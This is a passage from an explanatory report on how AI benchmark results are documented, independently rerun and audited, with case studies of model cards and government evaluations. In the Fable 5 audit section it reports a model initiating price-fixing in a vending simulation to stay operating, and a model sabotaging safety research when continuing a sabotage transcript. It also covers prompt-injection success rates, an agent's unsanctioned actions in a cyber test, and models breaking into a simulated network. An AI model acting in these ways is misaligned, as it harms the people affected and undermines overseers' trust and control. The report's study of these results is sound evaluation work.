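
A reader can't tell from this record that Heron repaired 62 of the 100 programs. If eight runs had crashed and the harness had dropped them, 57 repairs out of the remaining 92 would also give 62%. If Northgate had counted those crashes as failures, Heron would have scored 57%, one point below the 58% that Southmoor published for Kestrel.

The blank also makes a rerun hard to interpret. If an outsider counts crashes as failures and gets 57%, Northgate's score may have been too high, or the outsider may have reproduced the same results and only counted them differently. Northgate could settle this by adding one number to the record.

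### The Evaluation Cards audit

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measures how common such gaps are. The team is part of the EvalEval Coalition, a network of researchers who study AI testing. By June 4, 2026, the team had combined 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, mostly from leaderboards, harness logs and other researchers' contributions. Each main finding has a different denominator.

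| Finding | Measured over |
|---|---|
| 96.5% lacked at least one basic field needed for a rerun | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| On average, developers filled in 0.0% of the basic fields and third parties 16.6% | 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both sides had reported |
| 98.2% had only one reporter | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range in 51.9% | 181 groups of scores from several organisations |

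For most tests, the basic fields were only temperature (which controls how random the answers are) and maximum output length. For tests of agents, the audit also required the harness, the agent's plan and its limits. No agent result in the collection included the plan or the limits.

The last row covers 94 groups out of 181, a tiny part of the collection, so it doesn't show that half of all published scores are disputed. Nobody knows whether results that only one organisation has reported would hold up similarly. The audit also did not account for sampling error, so some of these differences could be due to chance, especially on short tests.

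Scores published under the same model name can differ widely. The open model QwQ-32B scored 76.4% and 70.4% on two leaderboards for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but 12.0% on a third, so the setup or the scoring must have differed. On the same benchmark, one organisation reported 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" and another reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

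Automatic collection can cause this kind of confusion. When Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 names, their software had matched 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks and 86.7% of metrics. Merging two benchmarks creates a false disagreement, while splitting one in two hides that several organisations have tested the same thing.

A field may also be blank because the software missed a setting that the developer disclosed in a footnote. This matters most for the 0.0% figure, because model cards often describe settings in prose. Some blanks are also harmless. When a harness marks a multiple-choice question by checking which option the model assigns the highest probability, temperature has no effect, but the June audit still counted an unstated temperature as missing.

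In another way the audit was too lenient, because a result could pass with only a temperature and an output limit, even if nobody had published the prompt. So 96.5% is a good measure of how poorly the collected records document the tests, but only a rough guide to how many results an outsider could reproduce.

The coalition has since changed its definition. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed*, it now looks for up to eight items, depending on the kind of test:

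- sampling settings
- reasoning budget
- output length
- harness
- harness version
- how an agent shortens its history when it runs out of room
- which part of the test the model took
- number of attempts

The list still omits prompts, crashes and full outputs. On the coalition's live tracker, *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, 78% of 134,652 combinations lack at least one applicable item. This doesn't show that reporting has improved since June, because both the definition and the collection have changed.

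### One format or many?

The Evaluation Cards audit draws on Every Eval Ever, a common file format and public database that Batzner and colleagues created so that people could compare results from different harnesses. Each record lists the model tested and where it ran, who ran the test and whether they also made the model, the settings, and what the score means (for instance, whether lower is better). A second, optional file holds the individual answers. Free software converts logs from the three shared harnesses into this format.

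Nobody can edit a record once the database has accepted it. A correction is a new record that links to the old one. If two organisations report different scores, the database keeps both. OpenAI's comparison table for GPT-6 Astra changed after publication, and a system like this would have kept both versions.

The format accepts incomplete records, which was probably the only way to collect some 229,000 results by May 2026, since a strict standard would have excluded most of the results already published. But the database is better for finding results than for repeating them, because more than 98% of the records don't identify the service the model ran on, and 71% came from one source, the research-paper website alphaXiv.

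*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short form for developers to fill in, designed to be easy to write, easy to understand and visible wherever people get the model. It lists each ability tested, the benchmark, the metric and the score. Developers must also report a score obtained without worked examples in the prompt, so that readers have a common basis for comparing models, but six of the nine ability tests in the sample card for the open model OLMo 2 have no such score. The form has no dedicated space for the harness version or token limits, so it would help a buyer more than someone trying to rerun the test.

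Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) designed their template, ReproEvalCard, for rerunning evaluations. They examined 55 research papers about systems built from language models and found that 75% didn't report how they controlled randomness and 61% lacked records of the intermediate steps. Academic authors evidently leave out a lot too, even though they have no product to sell.

The main disagreement is over who should compile the information. Dhar and colleagues argue that developers should fill in the form at release, because they know their models best and have already run the tests. Reuel and colleagues doubt that many will, because developers haven't widely taken up similar forms in the past, and prefer to collect the information automatically. But software can't collect a setting that nobody has published. The most practical solution is for developers to release the log that their harness already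 produces. Releasing it takes little extra work, and the log contains more information than any of the short forms.

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, has a simpler system called Community Evals. Anyone can propose a score for a model's page, and a badge shows whether the score is from the model's author, is from someone else or has been independently verified. The only required fields are the benchmark, the task and the score, though contributors can link to a full record. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* notes that a model's author can hide results on the model's page, which makes it a poor place to look for unfavourable ones. Most of the models in launch tables aren't on the site, because their developers don't release them for download.

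A complete record doesn't make a comparison fair. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present good documentation as proof of a good test. Northgate could give Kestrel a worse prompt than it gives Heron and still document every setting, but outsiders could then see the prompt and object.

### What developers have reason to withhold

Some of this information should stay private. If Northgate published every answer to Mend's 50 private tasks, it would reveal much of what the tasks contain. It could still publish the settings and whether each model passed each numbered task, which would let readers calculate a paired error bar without seeing the tasks.

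Testers can check that they used the same questions without revealing them. EleutherAI's harness can record a hash, a short code calculated from the text, for each question and prompt. If two testers' hashes match, their texts almost certainly match too, but it is impractical to work out a long question from its hash.

In safety tests, a model's answers may include a working cyberattack or useful steps towards a weapon. A developer can reasonably keep those answers private, but this doesn't justify withholding the number of attempts, the refusal rate or the marking rules. A government institute could mark a sample of the answers again and publish how often its marks matched the developer's.

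Trade secrets are a weaker excuse. Dhar and colleagues accept that companies may need to protect details of their training data and design, but argue that they can and should report test results clearly. This is convincing for question-and-answer tests but less so for tests of agents, because a company's private harness may itself be a valuable product. In that case, the company could publish a second score from a shared harness, so that readers could see how much of the lead depends on software they can't inspect.

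Hosted models can also change or disappear, and no record can prevent that. A dated version name helps only while the developer keeps that version available. Logs from Inspect include the provider's IDs for requests and responses, so a tester can ask the provider about a particular answer, but this works only if the provider has kept its records and is willing to check them. Judge models disappear too, which forced Anthropic to replace the one for a test of research reports. Once a model is retired, outsiders can no longer repeat its half of the comparison, but they can still mark its answers again if the developer has published them.

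## What have independent reruns found?

When an outsider repeats a fixed-question test, the result is usually within a point or two of the developer's. Results on agent tests vary more and are often a few points lower. Much larger gaps occur, but most have an identifiable cause, such as a different model version or a safety filter that stopped the model from answering. The evidence is limited, though, because most published results have not been independently repeated.

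### Who repeats the tests

The companies Artificial Analysis and Vals AI test most major models soon after release. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in its Intelligence Index, and the five with private tasks carry 60% of the weight. With the developer's cooperation, the company sometimes tests a model before launch, as it did with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Vals AI runs all its own evaluations, according to its home page, *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*. Four makers of web-search tools are its partners in an index that compares such tools, and anyone who uses that index should know this.

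The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests models on unfamiliar puzzles, accepts donations and free computing from AI developers. Its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, bars sponsors from seeing private tasks or delaying results, and requires staff with an interest in a developer to stay out of decisions about that developer's models. Epoch AI is also a non-profit, but OpenAI paid for its best-known benchmark, FrontierMath. METR, another non-profit, estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. It has accepted free model access and computing credits from developers, but not payment for its evaluations.

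Two government bodies have deeper access. AISI, part of the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, studied more than 30 advanced systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Both bodies have tested models with safety filters switched off, which private evaluators can rarely do, but they too depend on agreements with the developers for this.

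### How close are the scores?

Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Flash* gives Epoch's own results for several models from late 2025. The table compares three of these results with the scores Google and Anthropic published at launch.

| Model | GPQA Diamond, developer | GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI | SWE-bench Verified, developer | SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.4% | 89% | 78.0% | 75% |
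| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.9% | 93% | 76.2% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.0% | 86% | 80.9% | 77% |

On GPQA Diamond, the science test, the differences are within 1.5 points and go both ways. The test has only 198 questions, so chance alone could easily produce differences this small. On SWE-bench Verified, where the model works as an agent, Epoch AI's results are 3 to 4 points lower for all three models. A shift that affects every model about equally probably comes from the setup. CAISI's scores on this test also tend to be lower than other people's, which it attributes to differences in prompts, harnesses and token budgets.

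The three models rank in the same order whoever tests them, so the shift doesn't affect the ranking as long as the scores being compared come from the same column. If Google had printed its own 78.0% for Gemini 3 Flash beside Epoch AI's 77% for Opus 4.5, Flash would have appeared to be ahead, although it scores lower than Opus 4.5 under either tester.

Results from 2026 are similar. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic's scores for Opus 5 and Fable 5 were within 3.3 points of those on the public leaderboards, some higher and some lower. CAISI reproduced the GPQA Diamond score that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported for its V4 Pro model. It also reproduced the scores that Z.ai, another Chinese company, had reported for its GLM-5.2 model on GPQA Diamond and the 2026 AIME.

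Reproducing a score can depend on a small detail. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that the model scored 5–10% lower on other mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. An evaluator who hadn't used the prompt might have concluded that Z.ai had exaggerated.

An evaluator sometimes reports different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. CAISI's July assessment gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, the test of turning software flaws into attacks, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Later that month, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% and did not explain the change. If a developer had reported the higher figure and CAISI the lower, readers might have suspected the developer of inflating its score.

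### OpenAI's o3 and the missing 15 points

The best-known failure to reproduce an announced score involved OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that the model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, at a time when other models solved about 2%. After OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI measured its score at about 10%.

Epoch AI used a newer set of 290 problems, while OpenAI's result came from 180, but this difference can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solutions. If the larger set contained the original problems, those 45 solutions would have given 15.5% even if the model had failed every new problem.

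OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the one tested in December. OpenAI had also let the December model use much more computing, and may have used a better harness. Its original chart included a lower score, obtained with less computing, that was close to Epoch AI's. So the 25% score was probably genuine, but customers never received the system that achieved it. Rerunning the test on the released model showed that the December score was a poor guide to the product, but could not show whether that score was accurate.

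### When the scores agree but the verdicts don't

CAISI (2026) could reproduce DeepSeek's score but disagreed about how capable V4 Pro was overall. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI judged it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
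|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
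| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, by 1 to 5 points. It lost by 14 to 17 points on hacking, PortBench and the abstract puzzles. A developer could therefore make the two models look about equally good by choosing mostly science and mathematics tests.

CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI then rescaled ability so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have about a 76% chance.

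These figures depend on how much each field counts. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so the three fields in which DeepSeek's model did worst made up 60% of the total. Someone choosing a model for school mathematics would reasonably weight them differently. But CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and there is no sign that DeepSeek did the same.

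CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so outsiders can't check whether its tasks are fair. But the gap was even bigger on ARC-AGI-2, which comes from the ARC Prize Foundation. The scores alone can't show whether the private tests exposed contamination in the public ones or DeepSeek's model is weaker at those kinds of task.

The disagreement over GLM-5.2 was narrower. Z.ai claimed that, on standard coding benchmarks, the model was the strongest open one and roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in ability. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight (downloadable) model for coding. But GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker there than even the older Opus 4.6.

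### Is an American government evaluator neutral?

CAISI works for a government that wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, and this has sometimes affected how it presents its results. NIST's 2025 announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, listed "adoption" among the ways DeepSeek lagged, although popularity isn't a technical fault. It also presented the growing worldwide use of Chinese models as a finding.

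The 2026 assessments are more even-handed. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 at their developers' recommended settings and published several favourable results. None of the public hijacking attacks it tried worked against GLM-5.2. CAISI also compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model similar in both ability and price, rather than with a more expensive model that would have been easier to undercut. DeepSeek V4 Pro was still cheaper on five of seven tests.

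In the capability tests for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI, the evaluators switched off the filters around the leading American models. This is the right way to find out which country's models are more capable. But it favours the American models from a customer's point of view, because customers can't buy the unfiltered versions, whereas anyone can download GLM-5.2.

In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. British involvement makes this result somewhat more credible, although the British and American governments are allies. CAISI's basic finding that the leading American models are ahead is probably sound.

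The bigger problem is that in June 2026 the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, described this as a pause while the government put a new executive order into effect. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House had removed the centre's new leader, Collin Burns, in April after four days in the job, partly out of hostility to Burns's former employer, Anthropic.

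Both parties objected. A letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026) urged the government to let CAISI publish where possible. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce secretary to ask why CAISI no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. Omitting those findings spares Chinese developers some bad publicity, so political interference doesn't always work against China.

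CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 after the June order. Every 2026 assessment of a particular model on NIST's list of CAISI news concerns a Chinese model. Those assessments use American models as the standard of comparison, while any faults CAISI finds in American models before release mostly stay private. The public therefore sees a selection of results that isn't neutral, though the measurements themselves may well be.

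Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported in October that three of the centre's senior officials would answer to two of the president's advisers. By then the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### Claude Fable 5: which model took the test?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters that checked each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, when a filter flagged a prompt in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, which is called fallback. The programming product Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log entry, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Developers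 using Anthropic's API got a refusal, and could either retry the prompt on Opus 4.8 or count the task as failed.

In Vals AI's tests, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score to 55.56% and the rank to 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers in the higher score.

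Vals AI's 93.18% is only weak confirmation of Anthropic's own result, which the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives as 94%. CAISI measured Opus 4.8 alone at 90.9%, so Vals AI would have got a similar score even if Fable 5 had refused every question and Opus 4.8 had answered them all.

The filters affected scores less on broader collections of tests. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's Vals Index score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) states that fallback mainly affected four benchmarks, including GPQA. Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers and ranked Fable 5 first on its index with a score of 64.9. It found that about 8% of the index tasks had fallen back to Opus 4.8.

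On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 scored 22.0% overall, 2 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Filters diverted some tasks to Opus 4.8, which widened the gap. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, 1 point behind GPT-5.5, while the pass rate on the diverted tasks was 17.6%.

Testing a model with filters measures something different from testing the same model without them. Suppose the filters flag a share *f* of the tasks. The new model solves a share *p* of the unflagged tasks, and the replacement model solves a share *q* of the flagged ones. Without filters, the new model would have solved a share *u* of the flagged tasks.

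| How the evaluator runs the test | Score | Who needs to know it |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on, refusals count as failures | (1 − f)p | Customers who have no replacement model |
| Filters on, another model takes over | (1 − f)p + fq | Customers who use fallback |
| Filters off | (1 − f)p + fu | Anyone judging what the model could do if the filters failed |

An outside evaluator can measure the first two scores but can't calculate the third, because *u* is unknown. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which covers the next version, shows how uncertain the third score can be. On SRE Bench, other Claude models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% (60 tasks) with their help and 10.69% (28 tasks) when Vals AI counted the tasks they helped with as failures. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (42%). If the unfiltered model had done all 262, it could have scored anywhere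 from 10.7% to 85.1%.

Only someone with access to an unfiltered version can narrow that range. CAISI had that access for its GLM-5.2 assessment. It sensibly tested the American models' ability with their filters off and their resistance to misuse with the filters on, in the configuration the public gets.

A score measured with filters on can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. After launch, Anthropic changed the filter for AI engineering so that it also passed requests to an Opus model, and updated the model card to reflect this. Evaluators should record the test date and the share of tasks that the filters affected, as Vals AI did for Fable 5.1.

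The ARC Prize Foundation published no verified score for Fable 5 at launch because it requires every developer to agree not to keep its test questions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) requires the company to keep all prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, on every platform, to look for misuse. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests but offered to run them later if it could keep the questions private.

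Each rule is reasonable on its own, but a developer's terms of service had prevented an independent test without Anthropic having to forbid it.

### Evaluators make mistakes and depend on developers

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a test that uses a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes.

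AISI disclosed that a setup error had given the model extra access to the network. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the error can't explain why the newer models did so much better. But it makes the test weaker evidence that they could break into such a network from the intended starting point. The simulation also had no security staff trying to stop them, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks were off.

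AISI tested only OpenAI's models, so the result doesn't show whether they are better at hacking than Anthropic's or Google's. AISI expects to test other developers' models later.

AISI deserves credit for its disclosure, and other evaluators have made mistakes too. Epoch AI had to correct or remove about four in ten FrontierMath problems. CAISI left ARC-AGI-2 out of its cost comparison because of technical problems with its run of GPT-5.4 mini. AISI has also published a report on an agent that took unsanctioned actions during a routine cyber test, and in October it described changes to its testing security. A rerun that disagrees with a developer's result is therefore not necessarily correct, and without full run records outsiders often can't tell which side made the error.

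Money limits what evaluators can check. The ARC Prize Foundation spends at most $10,000 on a run and doesn't average over repeated runs, so luck affects its scores more than if it could afford to repeat them. For its newest test, ARC-AGI-3, it may report two scores for one model, one from a minimal harness and one from a harness with the developer's own tools for managing long conversations. The foundation labels both clearly, but a developer could easily quote the higher score without its label.

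Late results are less useful because buyers and journalists have often made up their minds by then. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI's assessment is dated July 8 but gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so that version can't have come out until at least a month after the model. When the ARC Prize Foundation tests a model before release, it requires itself to publish the result within 30 days of the release, and no sponsor can extend that deadline.

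## How would one audit a comparison, step by step?

An auditor takes one sentence a developer published, traces it back to the test runs behind it, repeats some of those runs and reports whether the sentence holds. The first few steps need only public documents. The later ones need access to the models, and some need the developer's private records.

The example here is a safety claim from the summary of the June 2026 model card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic wrote of Mythos 5: "It shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers."

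### State the exact claim

That sentence names no competitor, test or measure, so it is hard to say what result would contradict it. Anthropic is more precise later in the card. In the list of key findings, it calls Mythos 5 "field-leading" on Petri, an open-source alignment test. More than 120 pages into the card, it ranks the model level with other recent Claude models as the "best-aligned publicly accessible model" by almost all of Petri's measures. In the alignment summary of its launch post, Anthropic compared the model only with its own Claude Opus 4.8.

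An auditor would therefore rewrite the claim to say that, in June 2026, Mythos 5 matched or beat each listed competitor on nearly all of six Petri measures. The measures are misaligned behaviour in general, cooperation with misuse, deception of users, sycophancy (unprompted flattery), encouragement of delusions, and how often the model mentions that it may be in a test. The auditor would also correct the phrase "publicly accessible", because Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners.

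### Trace the numbers and match the settings

In Petri, an AI model called the investigator plays the user, invents tool results and tries to draw the tested model into bad behaviour. Judge models then score the conversation. Anthropic created Petri, but the non-profit Meridian Labs now maintains it. Meridian and the UK AISI ran this comparison. They gave every model the same 173 starting instructions, used investigators from Anthropic and OpenAI, and averaged the scores of three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This comparison is much better evidence than a developer's private test judged by its own model.

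Tracing can also turn up small inconsistencies. Anthropic describes Petri's set of scenarios as about a quarter the size of its in-house audit, but Petri's 173 scenarios are closer to an eighth of the audit's roughly 1,450 starting instructions. There may be a simple explanation, and the ranking doesn't depend on it, but an auditor should ask about the discrepancy.

The settings are harder to trace. In the text of the Petri section, Anthropic doesn't give each model's reasoning effort or state whether competitors' safety filters were on. Model versions also need checking. The same card includes a separate AISI test of whether models sabotage safety research, which used a pre-release version of Mythos 5 but the released versions of older Claude models.

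### Look for what is missing

An auditor looks for omitted competitors by listing the models that were on sale when the developer ran the test, and for omitted tests by reading the whole card, not just the summary.

In this case, the card contains a second comparison with a competitor. Andon Labs had Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 run competing vending machines in a simulation, and told them that only the most profitable would keep operating. Fable 5 was the only one to initiate price-fixing, which it had described as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". None of Fable 5's requests triggered a filter, so the simulation tested the model it shares with Mythos 5. Anthropic published the result but left it out of the summary. The result contradicts a claim as broad as "more aligned behavior", although one business simulation doesn't outweigh 173 varied scenarios.

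Missing runs are the hardest to find. Outsiders can't tell how many versions of Mythos 5 Anthropic tested, or how it chose between them.

Contamination is also a concern, because Petri's scenarios are public. As with Opus 5, Anthropic states that its alignment tests mostly avoided material from training. But it also ran alignment tests throughout the later stages of training, including an in-house Petri-style audit, so it could have adapted the model to this kind of test without training on any Petri scenarios. An auditor could write new scenarios and check whether the model still leads.

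### Rerun a random sample

Few auditors can rerun every result, but they can learn a lot from a random sample. Suppose Northgate, the invented developer of Heron, publishes a table with 40 rows, four of them wrong. If an auditor reruns ten rows chosen at random, the chance of missing all four errors is (30 × 29 × 28 × 27)/(40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or 30%. With 20 rows, it falls to 5%. The auditor should draw the sample after Northgate has handed over its records, so that nobody can tidy up the records for the chosen rows first.

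An outsider can download Petri and run it on competitors' models, but independent evaluators couldn't test Mythos 5, as *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* noted. Fable 5 is a poor substitute because more than half of the conversations fell back to an Opus model when Anthropic tested it with filters on, using prompts designed to elicit misuse.

Next, the auditor changes, one at a time, the settings that a losing competitor would dispute. The obvious candidate here is the Claude judge, whose score makes up a third of each average. The auditor can remove it without new runs by using the three judges' separate scores. Changing the investigator or the reasoning effort requires a rerun.

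Sometimes an auditor can find a mismatch but not measure its effect. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, treats these as separate questions. Its team checked every benchmark for 15 kinds of fault, 120 checks in all, and recorded whether they observed each fault even when they couldn't test its effect experimentally, sometimes because nobody could reconstruct the original settings. An auditor can validly report that the settings differed and the effect is unknown.

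The auditor then calculates the uncertainty of the lead, preferably from paired results on the same tasks. Anthropic's Petri chart shows 95% confidence intervals, and Anthropic is appropriately cautious in describing several Claude models as tied.

### Give a verdict

A claim stands if the evidence supports it as written and the rerun confirms it. It stands with limits if it holds only for certain tests, settings or dates, which the auditor should list. If essential records or models are unavailable, the verdict is that the claim can't be checked, not that it is false. A claim fails if the rerun contradicts it.

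The rewritten Petri claim is supported, with limits. Two outside organisations ran the models through the same scenarios with judges from three companies, but some settings are unclear, and only testers approved by Anthropic can repeat Anthropic's half of the comparison. The sentence in the summary is too broad, but would be fair if Anthropic added "on Petri".

### Simula's audit from documents alone

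In 2026, a team at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, audited this card using only documents. The team, led by Michael Riegler of Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS reports* page lists the full report as *The Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 System card: A Detailed Analysis*. Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied publicly.

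According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a summary of the report, outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal software, others on very large computing budgets or on configurations that customers can't get. The team found similar problems at OpenAI and Google, and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than either about contamination and comparisons with competitors. But it criticised Anthropic for no longer disclosing some details about contaminated training data.

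Its most serious criticism is that Anthropic reported declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". This is fairest for prompt injection. In the summary, Anthropic called Mythos 5 broadly comparable to its predecessors and highlighted its record result on Gray Swan's benchmark. It mentioned coding and computer use but not the browser test, in which 6.5% of attacks got past Mythos 5 and the safeguards then in use. The rate was 2.0% for the earlier Mythos Preview and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. (The rate for Mythos 5 fell to zero with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which it planned to deploy.)

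The criticism is weaker for conversations about suicide and self-harm, because Anthropic mentioned that decline in its summary. Mythos 5 responded appropriately in 54% of long conversations and Mythos Preview in 70%, but the margins of error are 14 and 13 points, so chance could explain the gap. Anthropic's experts also thought Mythos 5 was slightly weaker.

Simula made a mistake of its own in describing AISI's sabotage test. It wrote that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. This compares 14% for Mythos 5 with 2% for Mythos Preview, but both rates apply only when the model continued a transcript, written by testers, in which it was already sabotaging the research. When Mythos 5 started from scratch, AISI saw no sabotage. AISI called the increase noteworthy, so an audit should include the finding and state that condition.

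The summary also criticises a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notice to users. This was the first version of the AI-engineering filter, which Anthropic had replaced by June 11, two days after launch. Auditors, like developers, should state which version of a document they examined.

### Which steps need inside access?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs are the paper's very rough estimates.

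| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model, with filters on or off | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's internals, sample logs, staff interviews | Sloppy practices; cherry-picked results | $1 million or more |
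| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, data and decisions | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't yet feasible when they wrote.

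A reader who only checks documents doesn't reach any of these levels but can still complete some of the steps above. The third column in the next table is an estimate based on the access each level provides.

| Step | What outsiders can do for the Petri claim | Level needed for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim | All of it | None |
| Trace the numbers | Identify the testers, judges and number of scenarios | AAL-2, for logs of in-house tests |
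| Match versions and settings | Compare what Anthropic disclosed | AAL-2, to confirm that customers get the tested model |
| Look for omissions | Read the whole card and outside rankings | AAL-2 for a sample of runs, AAL-3 for all of them |
| Check contamination | Write new scenarios and run them on public models | AAL-2 for part of the training data, AAL-3 for all of it |
| Rerun and vary settings | Test competitors' models and the filtered Fable 5 | AAL-1, for Mythos 5 without filters |
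| Compute uncertainty | Read the intervals in the chart | AAL-2, for in-house results on each task |

In this case, Meridian and AISI could fill some of the gaps by publishing their settings and individual scores, if their agreements with the developers allow it.

Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for auditing one company's safety and security, but a comparison involves two. Northgate may give an auditor full access to Heron, but it can't give any access to Kestrel, which belongs to its competitor Southmoor. The auditor would then know Heron's faults far better than Kestrel's. OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same imbalance when they tested each other's models. Unless Southmoor cooperates too, the fairest test is to use both models as an ordinary customer would, and to report separately what the auditor learned from full access to Heron.

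### Audit cards

Readers also need to know how far to trust the auditor. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that every audit report state:

- who the auditors are
- what they evaluated
- how they did it
- what access and resources they had
- how they were chosen and paid
- who reviewed the work

For each item, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. This information can go in a separate document or in the model card itself.

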